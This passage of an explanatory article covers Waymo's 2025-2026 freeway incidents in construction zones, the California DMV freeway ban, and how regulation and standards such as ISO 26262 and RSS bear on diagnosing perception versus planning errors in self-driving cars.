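Waymo began freeway rides in November 2025. It paused them in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June, and returned to freeways in July (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*; CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). On November 5, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

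On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every city where it offered them (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The company said the incidents on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions, and its rides on city streets continued.

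Incidents like these don't appear in a count of injury crashes because nobody was hurt. The 82% figure also covers a period that ended in June, before the July return, and the software had changed since then. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, called the incidents "concerning" and welcomed the ban. Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco said the cars are still safer than human drivers but often fail to understand context, as WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) reports.

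The June recall filing, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), gave two possible causes for the earlier incidents: the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The first is a planning error and the second a perception error, and they need different repairs. A defined output between the perception and planning stages would help engineers tell the two apart. Waymo may have one, but the quoted wording is not enough to confirm it.

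The RSS rule for following distance would not have kept the cars out of closed lanes. An empty closed lane has no vehicle to follow, so a car can keep a safe distance from other vehicles while driving between the cones. A check could stop it only if the check included a rule about closed lanes and the car had recognised the closure.

### What regulators ask for

American requirements for self-driving cars mostly concern results. Companies report crashes under a federal order, which the road safety agency amended in June 2025 (Waymo, 2025). According to Freedom Bunker, since April 2026 California's DMV has been able to restrict where or how a driverless fleet operates, and police can cite a company for its cars' traffic violations. The freeway ban is one such restriction.

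Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before the ban is lifted, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). The DMV will also review the company's corrections. The reported conditions don't require a particular design, and the DMV can judge the cars' behaviour without access to the network's internal outputs. But one set of corrections had already failed, so Waymo may need to explain what caused the incidents as well as provide a run of successful drives.

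Requirements on the development process come mainly from industry standards. ISO 26262 specifies how manufacturers should define, develop and test a car's electronics and software. They should also trace each requirement to a safety goal, which is easier with separate modules because engineers can assign "detect a pedestrian at 40 metres" to the perception program, while a single network may have no part with that job. The standard covers hardware faults and software bugs, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car can meet it in full and still crash because its software, working as written, made an unsafe driving decision.
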